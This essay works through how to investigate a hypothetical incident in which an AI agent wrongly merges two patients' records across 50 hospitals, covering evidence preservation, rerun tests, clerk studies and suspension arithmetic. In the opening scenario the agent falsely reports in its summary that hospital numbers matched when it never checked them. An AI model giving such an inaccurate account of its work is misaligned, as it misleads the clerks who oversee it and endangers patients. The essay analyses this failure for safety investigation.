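Suppose 50 hospitals use the same AI agent to merge duplicate patient records. Every night a clerk at each hospital writes an instruction, the agent proposes about 400 merges with a short summary, and the clerk approves them. One night the agent merges the records of two women who share a name and a date of birth but have different hospital numbers. An allergy warning disappears in the merge, a nurse gives one of the women the wrong drug, and she nearly dies.

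The clerk had told the agent to merge anything with the same name and birth date, although hospital policy also requires the hospital numbers to match. The clerk had also approved the whole batch in under a minute. The agent stated in its summary that the hospital numbers matched, though it had never looked at them.

The developer can accurately say that the clerk broke the policy, and the hospital can accurately say that the agent gave the clerk false information. Before either goes further, someone should preserve:

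- the exact version of the model, with its settings, standing instructions and tools
- the full transcript, including which records the agent opened
- the patient database as it stood before the merge
- the clerk's screen and the times of each click, along with the workload and training behind them
- earlier batches from all 50 hospitals, in case the same thing has happened without harming anyone.

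The developer has the model and the hospital has the database, so neither can work out what happened that night alone. They should agree on an outside investigator at this point, before the results give one of them a reason to object.

The investigator then runs the batch in an isolated copy, 300 times with the clerk's original instruction and 300 times with one that follows the policy. Four patterns in the results would suggest different conclusions.

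| Wrong merges, original instruction | Wrong merges, correct instruction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 240 of 300 | 0 of 300 | The clerk's wording led to the merge |
| 240 of 300 | 210 of 300 | The agent usually ignores hospital numbers, whatever the clerk writes |
| 3 of 300 | 3 of 300 | The agent makes a rare error that the wording does not affect |
| 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | The reconstruction lacks something that was present that night |

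The last pattern does not rule out a fault in the model, because the reruns have failed to reproduce something that did happen. The first pattern is not conclusive either, so the investigator should also count how often the agent falsely reports having checked the numbers. If it usually does, the clerk's instruction started the failure, and the agent's false report then removed the clerk's best chance of noticing it.

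The human's part needs a separate test. Twenty clerks from other hospitals could receive the same batch and summary during a normal shift, in a safe copy of the system and without knowing which night the batch came from. If 18 of them approved it, blaming one careless clerk would make little sense, but if only two did, the lapse was unusual. Giving another 20 clerks an accurate summary would show how much the false one affected approvals.

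To decide whether to suspend the agent, the investigator can adapt the FAA's method:

Wrong merges before the repair = risky batches × chance of a wrong merge × share that clerks miss

If the repair takes 60 days, the hospitals will run 3,000 batches in that time. Suppose one batch in ten, or 300 in total, contains a pair of patients like these two, and clerks miss half of the wrong merges. In the second pattern, the agent would put about 105 wrong merges into patients' records even if every clerk follows the policy, which clearly justifies suspension. In the third pattern, it would put in about 1.5, and the decision depends on how dangerous a wrong merge usually is.

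The first pattern looks like plain operator error, but it also matters how many other clerks make the same mistake. If one in five uses the same shortcut, the hospitals should expect about 24 wrong merges before the repair. An error that common is a problem with the system, no matter who made it first, and the hospitals should suspend merging in that case too. They could safely resume after retraining only if the shortcut turned out to be rare and clerks reliably caught the wrong merges it caused.

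The number of reruns should also increase with the number of patients at risk. If an agent has no failures in 300 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Extending the test to 3,000 runs, which might take a weekend for an agent like this, would lower that limit to about 0.1 per cent if there were still no failures.

Merging can wait for a few days, so the hospitals should switch it off at once and keep the agent's other functions running. Software often allows a partial pause, which is harder with an aircraft. A simple rule that blocks any merge between different hospital numbers would then protect every patient from this error, much as comparing two sensors did for MCAS. Before they see any reruns, the hospitals and the developer should agree on what result would keep merging switched off, because afterwards each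 will be tempted to choose a threshold that suits it.

### When the operator really was at fault

Suppose instead the transcript shows that the agent had flagged the two women as a doubtful match and left them out, and that the clerk had added them by hand. The hospital, facing a lawsuit, announces that an AI system merged the records. Many people find this plausible, and the hospitals stop using the agent for 60 days.

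The hospitals have then not fixed what actually led the clerk to override the warning, perhaps a confusing screen or too much work, and the same problem will affect the next clerk and the next piece of software. The Ethiopian report on flight 302 raises a similar concern in aviation because it contains little about the crew's difficulties before MCAS activated.

Suspending the agent can also injure people. In 60 nights the 50 hospitals would merge about 1.2 million records. If clerks working alone make three wrong merges in 10,000 and clerks working with the agent make one, the suspension adds about 240 wrong merges. The developer may also retrain the agent to be more cautious about a mistake the agent did not make. If it then flags too many good matches, clerks will learn to override its warnings, which was the original problem.

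False alarms accumulate even when investigators are careful. If the model caused ten of 100 ambiguous incidents, a test that detects nine out of ten real cases and wrongly implicates the model in one in ten of the others would produce nine correct findings and nine false ones. After a few false findings, managers may start to dismiss the reruns altogether.

That error rate is tolerable for pausing one function over a weekend, but not for withdrawing a model that thousands of unrelated services depend on. Further reruns can separate many of the true findings from the false ones if the developer has kept the model and the hospital its records.
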